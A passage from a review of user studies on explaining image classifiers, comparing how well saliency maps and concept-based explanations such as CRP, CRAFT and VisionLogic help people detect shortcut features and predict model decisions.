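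The experiment is better evidence about how people evaluate a model than about what they can detect. Participants never had to say whether the AI had used the background, and some may have noticed that it had but considered this harmless. The AI was also simulated, so the experiment could not test whether participants could predict a real model's behaviour. All of them were novices, and a developer who has seen models fail on new backgrounds might be quicker to suspect a model.

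Participants also had no saliency map, so they could only infer the role of the background from its repetition across several busy scenes. A concept-specific map that highlighted the scenery would have shown it directly. Müller's first experiment did include a heatmap, but it always marked the people, so neither experiment tested whether a map helps people recognise that a model relies on the background.

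### Better concepts and added locations

Developers of newer methods can reply that people misread concepts because the concepts are unclear or because the display does not show where to look. Three user studies support at least part of this reply.

*FaCT* tested the effect of location most directly. In its study, 38 people rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. One group saw a given concept with maps of the pixels that had activated it, and another saw it without the maps.

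The maps raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average, and had less effect on those from late layers. This makes sense, because early layers respond to simple patterns that are hard to pick out in a whole photograph. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, and one for backgrounds gained 3. The background result is encouraging given the railway experiment, since people could understand a background concept once they saw its location.

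The average benefit of adding maps may be smaller than it looks, because the published chart of the comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them. Some of these will have scored low by chance and would probably have scored higher with a second group of people even without maps.

Two other studies tested whether people could recognise a concept in a new picture. Grobrügge and colleagues recruited 41 people to evaluate HU-MCD, and Elisha and colleagues used almost the same procedure with 58 people to evaluate ConEx. Participants saw a picture with one highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. They chose the concept that best matched the region, but could select up to three or none. They also indicated which concepts they found recognisable and described those in one or two words. Both studies compared their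 method with two older ones, ACE and MCD.

| Study | Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD, 41 people | HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% |
| | ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% |
| | MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% |
| ConEx, 58 people | ConEx | 72.13% | 70.48% |
| | ACE | 58.47% | 49.51% |
| | MCD | 34.32% | 62.28% |

The newer methods did much better in both studies, so how a method forms its concepts strongly affects how easily people recognise them. ACE scored about 43% in one study and 58% in the other, which suggests that the choice of classes, pictures or participants also matters. HU-MCD's 70% and ConEx's 72% therefore don't show which of the two is better.

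In the first study, people found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a given class look very similar, so people can recognise each one but not tell them apart. When the researchers counted only concepts to which a participant had given a unique description, MCD's share of recognisable concepts fell from 50.34% to 38.43%. HU-MCD's fell less, from 67.12% to 61.03%.

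Neither matching study can show how much location contributed, because every participant saw a highlighted region with every method. Measuring this would require another group that saw the same concepts without highlighting.

### Recognising a concept and understanding the model

A more basic limitation is that these studies tested whether people understood the concepts, not whether they drew the right conclusions about the model. Matching a highlighted tyre to a row of other tyres would be just as easy if the method's importance scores were wrong. Someone can do it without knowing whether or how much tyres contributed to the prediction, or whether the network would still recognise a car without tyres.

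In another part of the ConEx study, participants rated sets of the method's concepts for ten classes on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. The high correspondence ratings could give false reassurance, because ConEx tends to leave out background features.

Müller's first railway experiment provides more direct evidence of the gap. When the snippets showed people doing various things on or near the tracks, 93.8% of the names participants wrote mentioned the relation to the tracks, the same share as for precise matches. Most people had evidently identified the feature the snippets shared, yet they rated the AI lower than they did for precise matches. Their difficulty was in deciding what the variation between snippets revealed about the AI.

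Better images and maps alone may not overcome this second difficulty. People also need some idea of how classifiers go wrong, for instance that a model can reach the right answer by relying on the background. The railway experiments are the best evidence that novices often lack this knowledge or don't apply it, but they relied on ratings of a simulated AI. Asking people questions with known answers about a real model would provide stronger evidence.

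### Written explanations

Text can also convey what a model recognised. Müller suggests that a phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people see what a varied set of images has in common. A language model could even write a full explanation for each prediction.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to such texts. They collected seven visual explanations, including charts of the factors behind a credit decision and a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also process images, along with information about the classifier and its task. The model wrote a short guide to what the visualisation showed, how to read it and what it meant in practice. Each of the 128 participants rated all seven visualisations with and without the text, and the researchers varied which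 version came first.

With the text, people agreed more strongly that they understood how the model worked (up from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale) and trusted its prediction more (up from 3.76 to 4.01). Understanding improved most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often. An earlier test with 63 other people and an older language model produced similar gains.

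Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but the results for this group were almost the same. The more serious limitation is that participants rated their own trust and understanding, and Truss and colleagues did not check whether they had understood the models correctly. Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding. If people only feel that they understand a model better, their trust in it could rise without good reason.

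Parts of the text may also have encouraged trust directly. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present each visualisation as support for human decisions and to mention any known gains in accuracy, so the text for the circuit board cited an earlier study in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand the prediction for that board.

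None of the seven visualisations was a concept-based explanation, so the study does not show whether text helps people interpret concepts. It does illustrate a limit of adding text to a saliency map. The text for the circuit board said that the heatmap showed where the model had found an anomaly but not the type of defect, then advised the inspector to look for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component. GPT-5.6 Sol could only list what might be wrong in that area because it had no access to the classifier's activations. A method such as CRP could supply evidence of what the classifier had recognised, and a language model could put that evidence into words.

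Such a text could still mislead people if a concept's name were wrong or the concept had several meanings. Readers would be even less likely to notice the error if the text replaced the reference images. Truss and colleagues did not measure this risk, which would require showing people fluent but false explanations, or classifiers that rely on the wrong feature, and checking whether people's trust falls.

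## Do combined explanations help people detect reliance on a wrong feature?

A classifier that relies on a data artefact can easily pass its tests. Developers usually test a model on pictures they set aside from the training dataset, and if the training pictures of safes have watermarks, so do the test pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that accuracy then stays high until the model classifies pictures without the artefact, at which point accuracy can drop sharply. To find the problem earlier, someone has to examine how the model reaches its predictions.

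Detecting reliance on a wrong feature is much easier for people who already suspect a particular artefact and only have to check whether the model uses it. Most experiments have tested this situation, rather than that of an auditor who has just received an unfamiliar model and does not know what to look for.

### Pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption along the bottom. For one network the caption always named the correct class, while for the others random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have relied on the picture itself.

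They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge two of these networks from saliency maps. Each person saw one network's maps, made with Integrated Gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of a picture. After viewing four pictures of a class with their maps, participants rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network.

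The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption or considered the wrong one more important. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Participants were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

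Kim and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" and found that they closely matched what the networks had learned. They compared these scores with people's reading of saliency maps, but the paper does not report that any participants saw or had to interpret the scores.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) later described the experiment differently, saying that participants given TCAV scores were "almost always" right. It attributes this result to the original paper, which reports no condition in which participants saw TCAV scores, and gives no figure. It also says that one of the two networks depended on the text, whereas the original paper found that both relied more on the picture when classifying taxis. The claim about TCAV scores may refer to an unpublished test, but it carries little weight without a design or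 data.

Even a confirmed result of this kind would be weak evidence of understanding. Participants had to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and a participant with a score for each would only have to pick the larger number. Müller counts the study among the six that found an advantage for combining saliency maps with concepts, but it tested only saliency maps.

### The black border

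Achtibat and colleagues gave people a combined explanation in their experiment. The researchers retrained two copies of VGG-16. For the first, they added a black border to the training pictures of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border was a clue to the class. For the second, they added it to every training picture, which made it useless as a clue. The border was 9 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels across.

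All the test pictures had the border, and the researchers chose only clear-cut cases, so participants never judged a picture on which the border had a moderate influence. Cropping off the border lowered the first model's score for the class by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average. It changed the second model's score by less than 2%.

In September 2022, 125 Mechanical Turk workers took part, 25 for each of five types of explanation. Each worker judged 14 pictures, seven from each model. Four groups saw saliency maps from Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM or SHAP. SHAP measures how the class score changes when parts of the picture are greyed out. The fifth group saw a combined explanation with the four most relevant concepts in one layer and a suggested name for each.

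People who saw the combined explanation recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. The rates were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, while participants with Integrated Gradients maps did little better than guessing. Each accuracy in the table is the average of the two rates for that explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
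|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP's lead of 24 percentage points over LRP is especially informative because CRP separates the contributions that an LRP map adds together. CRP also led Grad-CAM, the best of the saliency maps, by 17 points. The Grad-CAM group came second in accuracy but was the least confident, and it rated its explanations almost as unclear as the CRP group rated its own.

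CRP's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose groups of 25 to make the differences significant. If they decided this after seeing some of the results, the calculated significance is somewhat overstated. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points, since the standard errors were about 3 points.

False alarms are a greater practical concern. With the combined explanation, people still blamed the border in 27.4% of cases where it had no influence. Suppose the border affected only 10 of 100 predictions and people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment. They would flag about 9 of those 10 predictions, but also about 25 of the other 90. Only about a quarter of their warnings would be correct, compared with about 15% with Grad-CAM. A developer could use these judgements to decide what to investigate,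 but would need to confirm them, for example by cropping off the border and running the model again.

### Why the combination may have helped

Participants knew which artefact to look for, because every question asked about the border. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the outcome. They recommend testing explanations on unexplored model behaviour and suggest studying people with different levels of expertise.

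No group saw the concepts without their locations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of showing their locations. Also, only the CRP group had expert-checked names to guide them.

Some of the advantage may instead have come from the weaknesses of the other maps. The border was the only thing at the edge of the picture, so a clear saliency map should have been enough to reveal its influence. But SHAP divided the picture into patches, and because the border ran through many of them, greying out a few had little effect. The Integrated Gradients maps were noisy, and LRP and Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the border even for the model that ignored it. A concept-specific map could make the border easier to see simply by removing other contributions.

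A coloured tint over an object would better test whether people need to know what the model recognised, because a saliency map cannot show whether the model relied on the tint or the object's shape.

### When nobody mentions the artefact

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared people who knew about possible artefacts with people who did not. The artefacts were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To create a flawed model, they added an artefact to the training pictures of one class. To test the model, they added the same artefact to pictures it had assigned to other classes. They considered the model flawed if it switched more than 85% of these pictures to the artefact's class, and normal only if it switched fewer than 10% for every artefact.

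The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or the prediction alone. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

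| What participants saw | Warned, normal model | Warned, flawed model | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction alone | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that when people had no warning, none of the explanations led them to reject a flawed model. When people were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

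Some participants may still have noticed a problem without a warning, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many. People who saw TCAV scores or SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, whether or not they had been warned. Among those who saw TCAV scores, the warning lowered the ratings of both models, which brought the flawed one below the middle of the scale.

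People's recommendations of a model are also an indirect measure of whether they noticed its reliance on a wrong feature. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) piloted a similar question and found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A middling rating from Adebayo and colleagues' participants could therefore mean that they missed the artefact, or that they saw it and did not mind.

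This study compares concept scores alone with saliency maps alone, and the paper describes no group that saw both together. Müller still lists it as another success for the combination. People did better with concepts than with maps only when they knew what to look for.

#### Why an unknown artefact is harder to find

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations without participants, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In the hand X-rays, a hospital tag marked the children who had not reached puberty. TCAV revealed the model's reliance on the tag when the researchers tested "tag" as a concept. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for the flawed and normal models did not differ significantly. A user who doesn't think to test the tag would therefore get no hint of the problem from the other scores.

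Saliency maps do not require the user to name a concept, but the user has to inspect a picture that contains the artefact. The researchers measured how closely the maps for such pictures resembled an ideal map that marked only the artefact, with 1 meaning identical. For the hand X-rays, the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 with the tag but no more than 0.21 with the blurred background. Even when the model did not rely on the tag, the maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal tag map. Such misleading maps could also explain some of the false alarms in the border experiment.

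CRP doesn't require anyone to think of the tag in advance, but the user still needs an image in which the artefact influenced the prediction, and the responsible channel has to rank high enough to appear in a short explanation. Other automatic methods may miss the artefact earlier in the process. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

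*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown artefacts. It proposes a way to measure how much information an explanation method provides about these artefacts. Detection requires this information, but people must also notice it and recognise that it indicates a problem.

### A choice between five attributes

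Sixt and colleagues tested a situation between these extremes. Participants did not know which features a model had wrongly learned, but they received a list of five attributes to consider. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks correlate with the class, while the background and the animal's posture were unrelated to it.

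Because a computer generated the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see the effect on the trained network. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the blocks 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The main experiment compared three displays, each with 50 pictures:

- A plain grid sorted pictures by how strongly the network favoured one animal or the other, without any further explanation.
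- Counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change for the network to change its prediction.
- The concept display illustrated five automatically discovered concepts with example pictures and highlighted the regions that corresponded to each concept.

Participants decided whether each attribute was relevant to the model, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They excluded 48 of the 240 people who completed the experiment because their written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding.

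| Attribute | Consistent influence on the model? | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The display evidently misled the concept group, which did much worse than the group with the plain grid and worse than chance. More than 80% of its members thought the background mattered, and about two thirds thought the colour did not.

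The participants' written answers suggest why. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant argued that if the legs mattered, only the legs and part of the spine should be marked, yet the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. Others could not tell whether the highlighting on an animal referred to its colour, shape or rotation.

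Concepts are supposed to resolve this kind of ambiguity, as in the example of the eyes in the age classifier. Sixt and colleagues expected the concepts to fail because highlighted regions cannot separate overlapping features. The example pictures could have separated those features if each set had shared just one attribute, but people did not find such a pattern.

The result applies only partly to CRP. Sixt and colleagues highlighted regions in the example pictures, whereas CRP also locates each concept in the picture being explained. The concepts in their study had no names and correlated only weakly with the network's output (coefficients between 0.21 and 0.34). A method that found clearer concepts might have done better.

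The success of the plain grid shows a weakness in the border experiment, which had no group that saw only pictures and predictions. People can sometimes find a wrongly used feature by comparing many predictions, so an explanation is worth its extra complexity only if it helps more than that comparison does. Only 59.2% of people who saw the grid recognised the influence of colour, compared with 82.3% of those who saw counterfactuals. However, the counterfactuals also changed the background slightly, which led some participants to believe that the background mattered.

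### Putting the artefact on the list

If users cannot be expected to guess an artefact, a method could find candidate concepts and let users pick out the suspicious ones. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tried this with six users in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. A concept bottleneck model scores each concept on a list and then predicts from those scores alone. The users examined two such models on each of two datasets and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. In one model, the concepts appeared as patches from training pictures, and users could also view examples of where a patch occurred. In the other, the concepts had names, such as "forest" or "hooked seabird beak".

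The researchers evaluated the users' choices indirectly, by using them to correct the models and then measuring accuracy on the group of pictures that each model classified least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For the bird classifier with patches, this accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% when they removed the marked concepts, and to 79.4% when they also retrained the model to depend less on them. For the one with names, removal lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%, probably because the model had few other useful concepts, but removal and retraining together raised it to 51.9%.

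The users had evidently marked concepts that were worth correcting. However, Enouen and Galhotra had no group that used saliency maps, and results for the model with names varied widely between sessions. They also replaced the users with a language model that judged the names, and the corrected bird classifier reached 58.3%. Once "forest" appears on a list, it is easy to see that it should not determine the type of bird, so the harder part is likely to be getting the artefact onto the list under an accurate name.

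Newer methods automate this step. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) isolate the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. A language model then extracts the concepts that recur. In tests with deliberately correlated sounds, the method reliably uncovered the shortcuts that classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. The researchers intend people to audit the resulting list, but the tests did not measure how well people would judge the shortcuts.

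A list of concepts may also contain both good and bad reasons for the same decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that image classifiers relied largely on relevant concepts, but that a significant share of the explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. An auditor would have to judge whether the irrelevant concepts mattered enough to make the model unsafe, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a border.

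For known artefacts, the border experiment provides good but narrow evidence that a combined explanation helps laypeople more than a saliency map does. It tested only one conspicuous artefact and did not separate the effect of the concept from that of its location. The benefit for unknown artefacts is unproven, because none of these experiments asked people to find one using a combined explanation of individual predictions. Given the results of Adebayo and colleagues and of Sixt and colleagues, the success with the border may not carry over to unknown artefacts.

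## Do combined explanations help people predict what a model will decide?

In the border experiment, participants knew which feature to consider and only had to say whether it mattered. Predicting a model's decisions is harder, because people have to find the rule behind the decisions and apply it to new pictures. For example, someone who realises that a classifier treats snow as the sign of a wolf should expect it to misclassify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

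Most of the evidence comes from one protocol, which Colin and colleagues developed for saliency maps. Fel and colleagues, an overlapping team, later used it to test CRAFT, which finds concepts by factorising a network's activations. Together, the two experiments cover all four groups needed to separate the effect of concepts from the effect of location.

### How the test works

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each type of explanation in each scenario. Participants first completed a practice session and a quiz on the instructions. In each of three rounds, they studied five pictures and then predicted the model's output for seven new ones. They never saw the true labels, since their task was to learn how the model behaved. The five pictures stayed available during the test so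 that people did not have to rely on memory. The test also repeated one picture they had just studied, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

The Utility score compares people who studied explanations with people who studied the same pictures and predictions without them:

Utility-K = P(ψₖ(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ₀(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a new picture x, ψₖ(x) is the answer of a person who has studied K explained examples, and ψ₀(x) is the answer of a person who has studied the examples without explanations. P is the probability that the person's answer matches the model's. The overall Utility combines the three rounds, and the published scores equal average accuracy with explanations divided by average accuracy without them.

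For example, people who saw CRAFT's full explanation for huskies and wolves correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the model's decisions in the three rounds, an average of 94.5%. People without explanations correctly predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Dividing 94.5 by 61.6 gives a Utility of 1.53, so the explanations led to 53% more correct predictions. A score of 1 means the explanation didn't help, and a lower score means people did better without it.

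Because Utility is a ratio, its maximum depends on how accurately people predict unaided. For huskies and wolves, the maximum was 1.62, but it would have been 1.11 if the unaided group had already reached 90% accuracy. It is therefore best to compare scores within a scenario.

### Three scenarios, three results for saliency maps

Each scenario represents a different reason for wanting to understand a model:

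- **Finding a bias.** A network trained on a biased set of pictures told huskies from wolves by the background. It was wrong about half of the pictures in the experiment, so people who simply named the animal would score 50%.
- **Learning an unfamiliar strategy.** A network distinguished leaves of two plant families, Betulaceae (which includes birches) and Celastraceae. The researchers chose families that people cannot tell apart by the leaf's shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge.
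- **Understanding errors.** A network trained on ImageNet often confused red foxes with kit foxes, a small North American species. Again, half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong.

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map. For huskies and wolves, all six scored above 1, and three significantly improved people's predictions. Grad-CAM scored highest, at 1.34. For the leaves, SmoothGrad and a plain gradient map, which shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, tied for the best score, 1.13. For the foxes, the best score was 1.00, so people predicted no better with any of the maps than the group without explanations did.

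The plain gradient map was among the least useful for huskies, and Grad-CAM did not significantly help with the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse patches suit a large area such as the background but not a leaf vein, whereas the gradient map breaks a large area into scattered dots. A combined explanation can therefore look better than a saliency map just because the map was the wrong one for the task.

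### What CRAFT's concepts added

Fel and colleagues gave one group CRAFT's concepts without maps and another group the full explanation, which adds a map for each concept. They also tested concepts from ACE, which groups image segments. The table gives the Utility scores, with average accuracy in brackets.

| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 (61.6%) | 1.00 (75.2%) | 1.00 (59.9%) |
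| Grad-CAM alone | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |
| Best saliency map in the scenario | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.13 (85.0%) | 1.00 (60.0%) |
| ACE's concepts alone | 1.15 (71.0%) | 1.05 (78.6%) | 0.78 (47.0%) |
| CRAFT's concepts alone | 1.38 (84.8%) | 1.12 (84.6%) | 0.88 (52.8%) |
| CRAFT's concepts and maps | 1.53 (94.5%) | 1.15 (86.1%) | 0.87 (52.2%) |

CRAFT's maps in the paper are Grad-CAM maps of single concepts, so Grad-CAM is the closest match for the location part of the explanation. Comparing the full explanation with Grad-CAM therefore shows roughly what the concepts added to a map. People who saw the full explanation were 12.0 percentage points more accurate than the Grad-CAM group for huskies and wolves and 3.5 points more accurate for leaves, but 1.5 points less accurate for foxes. Adding the maps to the concepts raised accuracy by 9.6 points for huskies and wolves and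 1.5 points for leaves, but lowered it by 0.6 points for foxes.

For huskies and wolves, concepts and location each gave people information the other did not. A map can show that the background matters without making clear whether the network responds to snow, grass or brightness, and crops of the background could show which. Each alone raised accuracy by more than 20 points over no explanation, but together they raised it by only 33, so their contributions overlapped, probably because maps and concepts revealed the same bias to many people.

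For leaves, the full explanation beat the best saliency map by only about one point. The maps may have helped people learn faster, since the group with the full explanation scored 86.2% in the first round and the group with concepts alone scored 78.8%. By the third round, the concepts-only group led 89.4% to 85.5%. With seven test pictures per round, such a difference could easily be due to chance.

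Adding concepts helped most for huskies and wolves, where the location already revealed much of the answer, less for leaves, and not at all for foxes. This fits poorly with the usual argument that concepts help by supplying what a location leaves out. If that were so, they should help most when two classes differ in a detail of the same body part. The pattern may arise because a background is much easier to recognise in a handful of crops than a particular shape of leaf edge or ear.

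Concept-based explanations were sometimes less useful than saliency maps. ACE scored lower than Grad-CAM in all three scenarios, and in the fox scenario, even CRAFT's full explanation scored lower than all six saliency maps.

These comparisons also have a design weakness. Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the ACE and CRAFT groups and took the scores for saliency maps and for no explanation from the earlier experiment. The two experiments recruited people at different times and required slightly different track records on Mechanical Turk. The new groups had only 22 to 32 members each, and the paper gives no significance tests for the Utility scores. It also reports 84 participants in the husky scenario, although the groups it lists add up to 76.

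### A later experiment with a very different score for CRAFT

An independent team has since repeated the test with CRAFT and got a much worse result. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to compare their own method with ACE and CRAFT. They recruited 531 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and analysed data from 465 of them. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so the team used pictures of otters and beavers instead.

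VisionLogic ranks the features in the network's last layer by their contribution to the predicted class and keeps the fewest top-ranked features that still produce the same prediction. To find the part of the picture that each feature depends on, it blurs an area suggested by a saliency map, trying larger areas until the feature's activation drops below a threshold. It then draws a box around that area.

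| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 (68.2%) | 1.00 (89.0%) | 1.00 (85.7%) |
| Uninformative maps | 0.92 (63.0%) | 1.00 (88.8%) | 0.93 (79.7%) |
| ACE | 1.01 (68.7%) | 0.96 (85.5%) | 0.93 (80.0%) |
| CRAFT | 0.89 (60.5%) | 1.00 (89.4%) | 0.92 (78.5%) |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 (85.3%) | 1.10 (98.1%) | 0.98 (83.8%) |

For huskies and wolves, people shown VisionLogic explanations predicted the model's decisions significantly better than every other group. For otters and beavers, they did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups but not significantly better than the group given no explanation, partly because that group already predicted 89% of the decisions correctly. For foxes, the groups did not differ significantly.

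CRAFT's score for huskies and wolves was 1.53 in its developers' experiment but 0.89 in Geng and colleagues' experiment, where it gave people no measurable help. The display may explain the drop. Geng and colleagues showed the explanations from all three methods as boxes on the picture, so that presentation would not affect the result. This made the comparison fairer in one sense, but it changed CRAFT's explanations, which were designed around example crops and a separate map for each concept. The pictures and participants also differed. Müller's warning about researchers testing methods they have just invented applies to both experiments, since each team found its own method to be the best.

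Chance probably explains only part of the gap. In the husky scenario of Geng and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 to 24 percentage points, depending on the group. If participants in CRAFT's original experiment varied as much, the 9.6-point gain from adding maps to concepts would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the separate benefit of showing location is uncertain even in the scenario where it was largest. CRAFT's 33-point lead over no explanation is far too large for such variation to explain.

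The success of VisionLogic is also weak evidence for combining concepts with saliency maps. Participants saw boxes and had to work out what the boxes had in common, much as they would with a saliency map. The experiment had no group with ordinary saliency maps, so the whole benefit could come from better locations, which were chosen by testing what the network needs. The boxes can also be large. In a check on 100 pictures, they covered a median of 24% of the picture for a vision transformer and 46% for a ResNet.

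The fox results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because, even without explanations, people correctly predicted 85.7% of the network's decisions, compared with 59.9% in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. People could only do so well without explanations if most of the network's predictions were correct or its errors followed an obvious pattern. The later version may therefore have tested people's knowledge of foxes more than their understanding of the network's mistakes.

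Running all the groups at the same time, with CRAFT's original display, would settle much of this. It would be inexpensive, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method at about $50 per scenario. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to test concept-based explanations on a larger scale, but treats the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies, not replace them.

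### Why the foxes are so difficult

Colin and colleagues tested two possible reasons why saliency maps failed with the foxes. The maps might have been less faithful, meaning worse at marking the pixels the network depended on, or more complex, as measured by the size of the compressed image file. Neither explained the failure. Across the scenarios, the most faithful maps were often among the least useful.

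Their third explanation was that the marked areas of the two classes look too similar for people to tell what led to each label. They cut out the areas that each type of map marked as most important and compared them across classes with a measure that approximates how similar two images look to people. The similarity scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes.

The results for the leaves fit this account less well. The leaves' scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, depending on the map. The areas marked by Integrated Gradients scored 0.41, as high as any for the foxes, yet these maps significantly improved people's predictions. Similarity may make a map less useful, but it cannot fully explain the failure.

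The two scenarios also differed in what people had to learn. In the husky scenario, one rule about the background explains both the correct and the wrong predictions. In the fox scenario, someone who learns to distinguish the two species perfectly will still predict only half of the network's decisions. To do better, people have to discover what makes the network mistake a red fox for a kit fox, and 15 examples may not reveal this if each error has a different cause.

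CRAFT's failure suggests that its concepts did not supply the missing information either. CRAFT builds a separate list of concepts for each class, so the lists for the two foxes could both contain ears, snouts and fur, and participants would have to compare two sets of similar crops to find the difference. The importance scores don't solve this problem, because they measure how much a concept affects the score of one class. A concept that raises both foxes' scores equally can rank high on both lists without affecting which fox the model picks. A list of concepts shared by all classes, like the one in FaCT, could show which concepts raise one fox's score more than the other's, but neither of the experiments with CRAFT tested one.

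A concept can also be too broad. Geng and colleagues found a feature in a ResNet that responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, and they suspect it detects triangular shapes. A viewer who saw only foxes would probably call it "ears" and miss the property that mattered. Another feature in the same network also responded to fox ears, and the boxes alone would not show how the two features differed.

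People can generally recognise CRAFT's concepts, so unclear crops are less likely to have been the main problem. In a separate test, Fel and colleagues asked 73 people which of five crops didn't show the same concept as the other four. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the crops showed narrower sub-concepts, the rates rose to 75% and 67%, although only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. However, the odd crop always came from another concept of the same class, and telling a saw blade from a tree trunk in pictures of chainsaws is much easier than telling a kit fox's ear from a red fox's.

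*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) considers two reasons why saliency maps fail in complex cases. The maps may reveal too little, which is the problem CRAFT addresses, or networks may not reason as people do, in which case the remedy is to change the network. Fel trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and they also became more accurate. If a fox classifier depends on features that people do not perceive or have no words for, a better display can help people predict its decisions only to a limited extent.

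### Predicting errors from a reconstruction

Giulivi and colleagues had more success helping people predict errors, although they used a different kind of test. Their method, perception visualization, reconstructs an image from the network's activations and shows it in the areas that Grad-CAM highlights. When the network misclassifies an object, the reconstruction should resemble the class it predicted.

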